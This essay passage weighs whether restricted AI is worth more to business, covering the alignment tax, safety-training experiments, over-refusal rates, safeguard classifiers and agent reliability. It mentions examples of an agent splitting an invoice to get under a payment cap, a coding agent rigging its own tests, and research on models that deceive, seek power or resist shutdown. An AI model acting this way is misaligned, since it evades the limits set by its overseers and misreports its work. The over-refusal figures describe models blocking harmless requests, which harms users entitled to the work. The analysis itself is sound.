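# Whether controllability and reliability make restricted AI more commercially valuable

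## The claim, its premises and the kinds of restriction

Companies that sell AI limit what their customers can do with it. A chatbot declines some requests, a coding assistant asks before it deletes a file, and a few of the most capable models are available only to customers the seller has vetted. A restriction here means any limit that a seller or buyer puts on what an AI system will do, what it can do, what it may access or who may use it. An unrestricted system has similar ability but markedly fewer restrictions. The difference is one of degree, because almost every product on the market has some.

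Some AI developers and safety researchers argue that restrictions can make an AI system worth more, at least to business customers, because companies pay for software that they can predict, limit and inspect. This contradicts the common assumption that restrictions lose money because they take up developers' time and turn some customers away, so a rival that skips them ought to be able to sell a more useful product for less. This burden is generally called the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or lost performance of an AI system that does what people intend, compared with one that does not. If restrictions do make AI more valuable, competition pushes developers towards safety. Otherwise, safety depends on law or on companies that are willing to give up revenue for it.

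### Who makes the claim

The claim's best-known advocates run Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its president, Daniela Amodei, said at Stanford's business school that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", in an interview that McDowell (2026) published in June. She argued that businesses are risk averse and that no company wants a model that hallucinates (makes up facts) more often. In January she had gone further in *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, a podcast from the investment firm Sixth Street, where she said that Anthropic's guardrails "drove demand for our products" and that competitors then had to offer their own. Her brother Dario Amodei, the chief executive, similarly told Kahn (2025) that "businesses value trust and reliability", in a profile of the company titled *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*.

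These claims all come from two people with a product to sell, and both have expressed reservations. Daniela Amodei said at Stanford that safety and business were in complete agreement "until pretty recently", but that they now conflict over timing, because customers want new models before Anthropic is confident that it can release them safely. In a podcast interview that Fortune (2026) reported in February, Dario Amodei said that the commercial pressure was already incredible and that he and his colleagues "make it even harder for ourselves because we have all this safety stuff".

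These statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because "safety" can refer both to restrictions that may win a company customers and to others that may lose them.

### Reliability, controllability, auditability and alignment

At Stanford, Daniela Amodei gave examples of safety that ranged from child protection to biological weapons, while her first example of what businesses want was fewer hallucinations. A buyer may care a lot about made-up facts and hardly at all about a weapon that would harm somebody else. Four narrower terms help separate these concerns. Suppose a company pays its invoices using an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools and acting on other systems.

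Reliability is how consistently the agent does the task correctly, across repeated runs and changed conditions. A reliable agent pays the right supplier the right amount on both the first invoice and the thousandth, even when a supplier changes the layout of its bills. Controllability is how far the people responsible for the agent can direct, limit, stop and correct it. For example, the finance department can cap payments at $5,000 or halt the run at noon. Auditability is whether someone can later find out what the agent did and on whose authority, so that an accountant in March can trace an odd payment from October to the manager who approved it. Alignment, as Kahn defines it, is whether a model adheres to human intentions and instructions. An agent that splits a $9,000 invoice into two payments to get under the cap has an alignment problem, even though it pays the supplier the right amount.

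A system can have any of these properties without the others. An agent that stops on command may still need to be stopped ten times a day, and a complete log of an agent's mistakes does not prevent them. A well-aligned agent can still misread a smudged figure, and a coding agent may consistently rig its own tests so that they pass.

Restrictions are a means to controllability and reliability. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work: "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" That is a question about reliability and alignment, and an unrestricted system could in principle do what it was asked. Anthropic's executives reply that reliability and safety are all but inseparable. They may be right, but a sale won on reliability supports the claim only if the restrictions, or the work that went into them, produced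 the reliability.

### Five kinds of restriction

*Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, groups protective measures into limits on capability, trained behaviour, detection of misuse, access control, and help for outside defenders. The last of these does not restrict the product. Access control includes identity checks on users and permissions for the model, which are better kept separate here because identity checks restrict the buyer and permissions restrict the buyer's software.

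**Behaviour.** The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests. For example, a bank's chatbot may refuse to tell a customer which shares to buy. The Frontier Model Forum treats it as an open question whether such training can be made dependable, and many developers add safeguard classifiers, separate AI models that check requests and answers and block or reroute those they judge dangerous. Classifiers make mistakes. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released its model Astra, it warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse and slow, pause or stop a user's task. Anthropic evidently believes that its customers dislike such interventions, since it promised 85% fewer on medical and biology questions with its new models, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users.

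**Capability.** The developer keeps knowledge out of the model or removes it afterwards, so that a medical assistant can diagnose a rash but has no information on how to make a virus spread faster. Kahn reports that Anthropic screens some scientific papers on dangerous viruses out of Claude's training data. But the same biology can be used for both vaccines and weapons. The Frontier Model Forum judges that removing everything with a harmful use would severely degrade a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Users can also restore the missing knowledge by including it in a prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

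**Permissions** might let an office assistant read the files in a shared folder but not delete them. They matter more as agents do more. In January 2026 Daniela Amodei told Sixth Street that Claude could now open, move or delete files on a user's computer, which it could not do a month earlier. Buyers can often set these limits themselves and loosen them as trust grows, so permissions fit the commercial claim better than any other kind of restriction.

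**Access.** A seller asks for proof of identity before it opens an account, or keeps a model from most customers. Anthropic withheld its Mythos-class model from most customers because of the potential for cyber warfare, and Daniela Amodei conceded in the interview with McDowell that telling customers so was uncomfortable. Ready Research's *AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy* groups acceptable-use rules with identity checks, and Anthropic lost a very large customer over one such rule. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026), President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated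 the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, and a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The case is a poor guide to ordinary commerce, because a government can punish a seller in ways that no private buyer can, but it does show that some customers object to a restriction strongly enough to leave.

**Monitoring.** The provider watches how customers use the system. It might notice, for example, that an employee's login has begun to send thousands of strange requests overnight. This can protect the buyer as well as the public. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) points out that thefts of customers' credentials are hard to detect for a provider that cannot see the traffic. But many businesses want zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider stores none of their prompts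 or outputs. Anthropic proposes keeping the data in cloud storage that the customer controls, a solution it developed with more than 100 customers. It may already have lost sales because of the conflict. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue still rose 45% in three months. He also blames some unpopular models and a strong competitor, so the share due to retention is unknown.

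### The argument in five premises

Advocates seldom set the argument out in full. A version that would actually support the conclusion needs five premises:

1. Unreliability and lack of control hold buyers back from AI that they would otherwise use.
2. Restrictions supply what is missing.
3. Buyers can recognise this and will pay for it.
4. The gain exceeds what the restrictions cost.
5. Less restricted rivals cannot take the market anyway.

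Most of what Anthropic's executives say in public supports premise 1, the least controversial of the five. Premise 2 does not follow from it. A cap on payments gives the finance department more control almost by definition, but removing a model's knowledge of virology does not make it better at paying invoices. Premise 2 is therefore plainly true of some restrictions and doubtful for others, and treating "safety" as a single good obscures this difference.

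Premise 3 requires buyers to distinguish a system with effective restrictions from one whose seller merely advertises them. There is some evidence that they try. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt that Claude was more secure, and Kahn adds that independent safety benchmarks support their view. However, Daniela Amodei described the available benchmarks to Sixth Street as "pretty outdated", and if she finds models hard to measure, a hospital's purchasing department will find it harder. Customers also chose Claude for other reasons. The design company Figma, for example, picked it for one product because its code generation was impressive. A rise in Claude's sales therefore cannot establish premise 3 without some way to separate the effect of its guardrails from that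 of its coding ability.

The question for premise 4 is how much protective measures reduce usefulness. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members build AI systems, accepts that they can reduce it, and Dario Amodei's complaint about "all this safety stuff" suggests that the reduction is not trivial.

Someone could accept all of this and still reject premise 5, which is about the market rather than any one buyer. A rival might reach the same reliability with fewer limits, or simply charge less. Kahn noted that at the end of 2025 competitors' models were considerably cheaper than Claude, and several Chinese companies were giving away powerful coding models. Daniela Amodei's story of competitors copying Anthropic's guardrails is the best reply, since it implies that they could not compete without them. But it also raises a problem for anyone who hopes to charge extra for restriction, because a buyer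 has no reason to pay one seller more once they all offer the same guardrails.

### The value of a task to a buyer

A simple formula makes the trade-off in premise 4 explicit. Let V be the average value to a buyer of each task that it gives to an AI system:

V = s × [p·b − (1−p)·h − k]

Here s is the share of tasks the system attempts, p is the chance that it succeeds at a task it attempts, b is the benefit of a success, h is the cost of an error, and k is the cost of running the system and checking its work. The bracket gives the expected value of an attempted task, which is the expected benefit minus the expected cost of errors and the cost of running and checking. Multiplying by s accounts for the tasks the system declines, which earn and cost nothing.

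As an invented example, suppose a success is worth $100, both systems succeed at 95% of the tasks they attempt, and running and checking each task costs $5. The unrestricted system attempts every task. The restricted one attempts only 95% of them, but its errors do less damage, perhaps because it cannot send money or delete records without approval.

| Kind of work | System | Cost of an error (h) | Share of tasks done (s) | Value per task (V) |
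|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly errors | Unrestricted | $1,500 | 100% | $15.00 |
| Costly errors | Restricted | $500 | 95% | $61.75 |
| Cheap errors | Unrestricted | $50 | 100% | $87.50 |
| Cheap errors | Restricted | $20 | 95% | $84.55 |

Where errors are costly, the unrestricted system brings in $95 of expected benefit per task, loses $75 to errors and costs $5 to run, which leaves $15. The restricted system loses only $25 to errors, so each task it attempts is worth $65. Because it refuses 5% of tasks, its average value is $61.75 per task. A sensible buyer would therefore pay up to $46.75 more per task for the restriction. Where errors cost little, the buyer loses more from the refusals than it saves from the reduction in errors, and the restriction leaves it $2.95 worse off per task.

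The two cases also differ in how much refusal a buyer should tolerate. When errors cost $1,500 and $500, the restricted system needs to do only about 23% of tasks to match the other system's $15. When errors cost $50 and $20, it needs to do more than 98%. A law firm and an advertising agency could therefore both be right to reach opposite conclusions about the same product, even if it blocked the same share of their requests.

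Each kind of restriction affects different terms in the formula. Permissions mainly lower h. Refusals and classifiers can lower h too, but every harmless request they block lowers s. Removing knowledge can lower p for work on neighbouring subjects, and an access rule sets s to zero for any customer it excludes. Monitoring may lower h by catching a stolen login early, but it raises k if the customer has to store and guard the records.

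The arithmetic simplifies in three ways. It treats a declined task as worth nothing, although an employee may do it instead, or an agent may halt halfway through a long job and leave problems that someone has to fix. It uses the same p for both systems, although advocates of the claim often say that safety work raises it. And h includes only the buyer's costs, so harm to anyone else is excluded unless a court, a regulator or public anger imposes a cost on the buyer.

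## The alignment tax and the case that it can be negative

A cap on an agent's payments reduces how much its errors cost the buyer but doesn't change the model's abilities. Advocates of restricted AI often go further and claim that safety work improves the model itself, so that it succeeds at more of what it attempts. Researchers long assumed the opposite, that safety work makes a model less capable, and they called this expected loss the alignment tax.

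### Where the term came from

The first recorded use of "alignment tax" was in August 2019, according to Wiktionary. The researcher Paul Christiano told a conference in San Francisco that people might have to choose between an AI that robustly tries to do what they want and an AI that is competent. He called the gap between the two the alignment tax and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI.

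Yudkowsky's *aligning adds time* compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner to build a superintelligence. The other hurries where it can, but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of producing an aligned system. He argued that the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer, or two years longer if that is less. Much of his support is analogy. NASA has written almost bug-free code at 100 times the cost per line, and most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding.

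These analogies concern the cost of making a product safe, not the price it sells for. A rocket that explodes is worth nothing to the company whose satellite it carries, so customers pay for the extra work. They do the same for hospital equipment, another of Yudkowsky's examples. Even with a large alignment tax, a safer product can therefore sell for more, provided that buyers value the safety at more than it cost.

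Christiano's alignment tax also covers less than companies usually mean by "safety" in their statements. According to a reader's summary beneath *AI alignment landscape*, the post where he shared his slides, he divided the problem of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's effects, and applied the tax only to alignment. Much of what businesses call reliability belongs under competence. Training an invoice agent to read smudged figures, for example, is ordinary product improvement, and nobody predicted a tax on that. Strong sales of a reliable model are therefore weak evidence about the size of the alignment tax.

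*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, describes two extremes. In the best case, the tax is zero, so aligning a system loses no performance and there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. In the worst case, alignment loses all performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Christiano saw two ways to deal with the cases in between. Companies and governments can accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

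### Three taxes and three kinds of competition

Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, split the tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The first is a performance tax, meaning any drop in ability compared with an unaligned version. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it as a subtraction:

tax = Φ(before safety training) − Φ(after safety training)

Here Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests. If the score rises, the tax is negative.

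Leike wanted a figure closer to money, so he proposed counting the extra computing that an aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. Suppose it can do so only by writing two answers to every question and keeping the better one. Its running cost doubles, which is a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers, but only on a tenth of tasks, it writes 1.3 answers per task on average and the tax is 30%. (Leike's own figure for this case is 40%, but that counts all four answers as extra, when the model would have written one anyway.)

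Leike's development tax covers researchers' time, computing and payments to the people who rate answers. He roughly guessed that InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that he and his colleagues had trained to follow instructions, cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3 itself. Most of that cost does not depend on the size of the model, so the tax should be proportionally smaller for larger models, although Leike expected companies to put more effort into aligning those.

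The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a raw model into one that is fit to release. For GPT-3, this took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote, OpenAI could do the same work in three months because it could reuse data and code. He did not expect the saving to last, because models will eventually do work that people struggle to judge, and the existing methods depend on human judgement. This tax causes the conflict over timing that Daniela Amodei described at Stanford.

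Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already made a similar division. A system can compete on performance, on the cost of building and running it, or on when it becomes available. But an alignment tax is measured against an unaligned version of the same product, which may not exist, whereas competitiveness is measured against whatever else people can buy. A company well ahead of its rivals can therefore lose some performance to alignment and still sell the best product.

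How much a tax matters also depends on the kind of competition. Kokotajlo imagined a race in which the first project to reach a certain level of ability keeps extending its lead. In that race, a rival system that is twice as capable and half the price loses if it arrives 100 days late. If AI spreads through the economy over decades, cost and performance decide the outcome and the arrival date is mostly irrelevant. Most business software is closer to the second case. A bank that expects to use an agent for years can wait three months for a better one, but it will notice worse performance every month it uses the agent.

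### The case for a negative tax

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text. The resulting base model has a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to help, so it may respond to a question by adding more questions. Most developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind people prefer. Researchers developed RLHF for language models partly as an alignment method, but it also made the models much better products.

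*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, builds on this experience. Its main example is GPT-4, which is far more useful and far better aligned than its base model. The essay calls this a negative alignment tax because the work that aligned the system also made it more capable. It adds that all the leading laboratories adopted RLHF, probably less out of concern about AI risk than because they could not compete without it.

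The early measurements mostly fit. InstructGPT lost some ability on standard question-answering and translation tests, as Leike recounts, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training text back in. The gain in usefulness was much larger. People who compared answers to real customers' prompts preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to the GPT-3 base model with 175 billion, even when the base model's prompt included worked examples.

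The alignment tax also seemed smaller for larger models. In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes" (quoted in Wiktionary). A 2022 Anthropic paper reported that alignment training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models below about 10 billion parameters (quoted in the essay).

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) found a similar pattern in base models, which have had no alignment training. Among eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scores for truthfulness and common-sense reasoning had a strong negative correlation. In larger models from several families, the two scores rose together. The size at which the conflict ended ranged from 120 million to 7 billion parameters, and some families trained on carefully selected text showed no conflict at any size. These correlations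 cannot prove that better reasoning makes a model more truthful. But buyers want truthfulness, so it is encouraging for the commercial claim that a model need not be less capable to be more truthful.

The essay's other evidence is weaker. It cites a survey of more than 100 alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. A researcher could disagree with that and still expect a large alignment tax, because goals can conflict without being mutually exclusive. The essay also attributes the safety gains of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, but OpenAI's public documents did not say whether it trained o1 this way.

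James Brady of Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, made the argument about profit rather than capability. He called an investment an alignment windfall if a company expects it to help align very powerful future AI and to improve the company's finances within 3 to 12 months. His favourite example was Elicit's own product, which breaks a research task into small steps that users can inspect. Those users stake their reputations on the results, so to them a transparent system is much the same as a valuable one. This is a good argument for auditability in work where accuracy matters, but it has little bearing on restrictions that do not help the user.

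### What to compare an aligned model with

Readers who replied to the essay questioned its choice of GPT-4's base model as the comparison. One objected that usefulness and alignment measure nearly the same thing in this case, since an AI that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned. This reader's example of a real tax was a base model that occasionally writes professional code with a deliberate hidden flaw, and a tuned model that reliably writes beginner's code without one. The fact that GPT-4 is easier to use than its base model does not rule out that kind of loss.

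A buyer has no reason to care whether an improvement counts as alignment or usefulness. The distinction matters a great deal for restrictions, however, because most of the improvement came from teaching the model to do what people ask, and only a small part of the training taught it what to decline.

Another reply concerned that small part. The commenter doubted that the model would have become less capable if raters had looked only for helpfulness and ignored harm, and thought it might well have become more so. The essay's defenders answered that refusals account for little of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. That is probably true, but it does not answer the objection, because a seller could keep the large improvement and avoid the small loss from refusals. Leike had expressed a similar reservation about his own evidence, since the preference for InstructGPT did not account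 for content restrictions, which might carry a further tax.

Brady's essay contains a partial answer. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, found it "totally amoral". It once suggested targeted assassination as the best way to slow down AI progress. Few companies would sell such a product under their own name, so some training against harmful answers has commercial value even if it adds nothing to the model's ability. That value depends on customers seeing the bad answers, so it does not extend easily to training against harmful answers to rare requests, such as one for help with a pathogen, which the buyer may never make or hear about.

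The alignment tax also depends on what else the money could have bought. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on alignment training and its model's score rises by five points, when the same sum spent on more computing would have raised it by eight. The tax is then three points, even though the training improved the model. The essay's defenders replied that some alignment methods may be the most cost-effective way to improve certain abilities. They may be right, but testing this would require comparing two models with equal budgets, and published experiments generally compare one model before and after safety training.

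The last objection was that a useful by-product of alignment research does not make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI, because a method that helps an honest agent plan ten steps ahead also helps a fraudulent one. The essay's defenders accepted this. The same problem arises commercially, because a rival can copy the part of the method that makes a model useful and omit the limits. A restricted product should therefore be compared with a model that has the same helpfulness training but no restrictions.

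### What safety training does to reasoning

Experiments on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, come closer to that comparison. Researchers train an already capable model to refuse harmful requests, so a change in its scores reflects the safety training alone.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been trained in reasoning. That training had raised its average score on three mathematics and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but had also raised the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%. The researchers then trained the model on 1,000 harmful questions, each followed by a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. Harmful answers fell to 0.8%, but the reasoning score fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model had any training in reasoning.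 On a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the number it solved fell from 12 to four.

A second set of 1,000 examples, with longer reasoning before each answer, reduced both the reasoning score and the share of harmful requests answered by less than the first set had. The reasoning score fell to 56.3%, and the model still answered 30.8% of the harmful requests. The training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so the development tax was tiny, but the performance tax was very large. In 2022, Anthropic had seen a tax in models below 10 billion parameters. This model was more than three times that size, so size alone evidently does not protect a model from the effects of clumsy training.

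A later paper, *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026), traced much of the damage to the choice of examples. The team suspected that the refusals did harm because someone else had written them, in a style unlike the model's own. Training a smaller relative of the same model, with 7 billion parameters, on the short refusals cut its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%. The team then had the model put the refusals into its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained a fresh copy on the rest. This copy scored 48.7%, so rewording the refusals removed more than three-quarters of the tax. The share of safe answers fell slightly, from 99.5% to 96.3%. The team also found that as few as 10 examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests, which suggests that some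 developers do far more safety training than they need.

The short refusals barely harmed reasoning in another experiment. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on them, and its reasoning score fell only from 74.5% to 74.3%. They trained a small add-on and left the model's original parameters unchanged, whereas Huang and colleagues adjusted every parameter. The two experiments also used different models, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

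Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the tax mathematically. Each step of training nudges a model's parameters in some direction. Call the direction that improves safety g, and the direction that improves reasoning r. If the two point partly in opposite directions, a step towards safety undoes some of the reasoning. The method replaces g with a corrected direction:

g′ = g − [min(0, g·r) / ‖r‖²] r

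The product g·r is negative only when the two directions conflict, and the formula then subtracts the part of g that opposes r. Otherwise the bracket is zero and g stays the same. This protects reasoning only approximately, because small errors remain at each step and can build up over a long training run.

The approximation worked well. In a model with 14 billion parameters, safe responses to a standard set of harmful requests rose from 77% to 100%, while the average score on five general tests rose from 73.35% to 73.84%. The higher average is weak evidence of a negative tax, because one extra problem solved on a 30-problem test accounts for the whole increase. Averages can also hide a loss that matters to a particular buyer. In a model half the size, the average fell by less than a point, but the score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

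| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Safety training | Reasoning or general score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Short, fixed refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Longer reasoning before each answer | 63.4% | 56.3% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short, fixed refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | The same refusals in the model's own words | 57.8% | 48.7% |
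| Lee and colleagues | 4 billion | Short, fixed refusals, with a small add-on | 74.5% | 74.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | Training that protects reasoning | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The experiments used different tests, so only the change within each row means much. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) had the same problem in *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety. They declined to calculate a combined effect because the tests and the assumed attackers varied too widely. Still, the losses in the table range from 39 points to none, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed alignment tax. Much of the tax in the worst cases came from poor methods.

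All four of these experiments trained models to refuse harmful requests. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied something closer to alignment in Christiano's sense, which concerns whether a model tends to deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. They built models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added invented documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AI systems could have done these things but behaved well. When the finished base models had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, it fell from 40% to 6%.

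The alignment tax was between two and four points on an average score of 49% across seven general tests. Each model took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the team could not repeat the runs to see how much of the difference was chance. The tax was small but apparently not negative, and the property gained in return is hard for a purchasing department to notice.

### False refusals and the cost of classifiers

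A model can retain its reasoning ability and still become less useful because it refuses harmless requests. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the short refusals that barely affected reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless requests from 0.8% to 32%, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's rate from 5.2% to 83.6%. Sun and colleagues found the same problem in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose false refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Extra training on harmless examples lowered that rate only to 22.3%.

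These percentages are higher than most customers would see, because the tests consist of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a stuck computer program. An accounts department asks few such questions, but security engineers and doctors ask them routinely, so the same model can impose almost no alignment tax on one customer and a heavy one on another.

Better methods reduce false refusals, but usually with somewhat weaker protection. Lee and colleagues told their models that a request was harmful, had them write refusals, and then trained them on those refusals with the instruction removed. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained this way refused only 2% of the harmless requests and kept nearly all of its reasoning ability, but it still gave harmful answers to 29% of the requests in one standard test, down from 53%.

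Developers can also put a safeguard classifier around the model without changing the model itself. Its abilities then stay the same, and the tax consists of extra computing and blocked requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that such a system, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, used 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a design in which a light check reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more computing. This design refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed about a fortieth of the computing of a classifier that examined every exchange in full.

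These costs are modest for a typical customer. A buyer might gain $87.50 from each task after spending $5 to run it. Even if the whole $5 went on computing, the 2025 system would add $1.19 to the cost of a task, and refusals would lose the buyer another 33 cents on average, for a total of just over $1.50. But refusals are unevenly spread here too, and a rate of 0.38% across all customers could be many times higher at a company that develops vaccines.

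### Which restrictions could have a negative tax

The alignment tax is most likely to be negative for training that makes a model follow instructions, respect the limits its user has set and avoid stating falsehoods. This training improves the product for the user, and comparisons between InstructGPT and GPT-3 show how large the improvement can be. An agent that reliably obeys "do not touch the payroll folder" is safer and easier to use. But such training may not count as a restriction, since a seller with no interest in safety would want it too.

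Permissions and records do not make a model more capable, but where errors are costly, they can still have a negative tax in the commercial sense. So can a few refusals. A bank that could be liable for bad investment advice may prefer a chatbot that gives no investment advice, and would pay for that refusal even if the chatbot answered slightly fewer questions.

With careful training, refusals that protect third parties can have almost no effect on a model's reasoning, but the experiments give no good reason to expect them to improve it, and the model will still refuse some harmless requests. There is similarly little reason to expect a gain from removing knowledge, though a narrow removal may reduce performance only slightly. When Tice and colleagues filtered out the 9% of their training text that discussed AI, the resulting model's average score fell by only one point.

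Classifiers and identity checks add expense and delay. A buyer can still benefit if they catch a stolen login, or if a regulator or insurer requires them. Otherwise, blocking questions about dangerous viruses doesn't help a company that never meant to ask them, and a company with a legitimate reason to ask has to get its answer another way.

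## Reliability: how error rates decide what a task is worth

Few companies ask an AI system about dangerous viruses, but all of them give it tasks that it can get wrong. In the invented example where an error costs $1,500, an unrestricted system that succeeded at 95% of its tasks was worth $15 per task. At 94% it would lose the buyer money, and at 99% it would be worth $79. Going from 95% to 99% therefore adds $64 per task, more than the $46.75 that the restriction added in the same example. Where an error costs $50, the same improvement adds only $6. Premise 2, that restrictions supply what buyers are missing, therefore depends largely on whether reliability comes from restrictions.

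### How small errors add up

An agent has many chances to fail in a long task. If the task has n steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability q regardless of how the others went, its chance of completing the whole task correctly is

p = qⁿ

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

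An agent that gets 99% of its steps right looks much like one that gets 99.9% right in a ten-step demonstration, but over 200 steps the first usually fails and the second usually succeeds.

The formula assumes that every mistake is final, which is too pessimistic. An agent that runs its own code gets the error message and can try again. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.1%, and its success rate on the 50-step task rises from 61% to 95%. But one mistake can make others more likely. An invoice agent that misreads the currency of an account will misjudge every later payment from that account, and its checks will use the wrong currency too.

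Failures also cluster by task. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, had agents attempt the same software tasks several times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This is better for a buyer than an even chance of failure on every task, because a company that can tell which jobs the agent always gets right can give it those and keep the others.

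### Scores from repeated runs

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails at random. To find out, researchers run each task k times. The pass@k score counts the tasks where at least one run succeeds, and pass^k counts those where every run succeeds.

Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of success at every task, while another always succeeds at four-fifths of tasks and always fails at the rest. Both average 80%. Over five runs of each task, the first agent succeeds at least once (pass@5) on 99.97% of tasks, but succeeds all five times (pass^5) on only 33%. The second agent scores 80% on both measures. A programmer who can test five versions of a program and keep one that works should care about pass@5. A bank whose agent answers each customer once, with nobody checking, needs the consistency that pass^5 measures.

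*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of whether reliability has kept pace with ability. It covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and uses two sets of tasks. τ-bench simulates a customer-service desk where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. GAIA contains 165 open-ended assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of the data and asked the agents how confident they were in their answers.

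Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents that could do a task often succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. They handled broken tools well, but many had trouble when a request was reworded from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem and don't always use the same one.

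These results are easy to over-read, because the team deliberately defined reliability so that it does not depend on accuracy. Their score for consistent outcomes on a single task is

(2r − 1)²

where r is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that improves from never doing a task to doing it four times out of five falls from 1 to 0.36, although most buyers would prefer the second agent. A flat reliability score is therefore compatible with a large fall in the number of errors. The finding means that the remaining errors are still hard to anticipate, which matters most to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and both companies have since released stronger ones.

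The team left error severity out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. If 99 errors cost $10 each and the hundredth costs $100,000, the average cost is about $1,010, and a buyer who has seen only the first 50 errors will badly underestimate it.

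### The length of task an agent can finish

METR's best-known measure of ability, the time horizon, also depends on a chosen level of reliability. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

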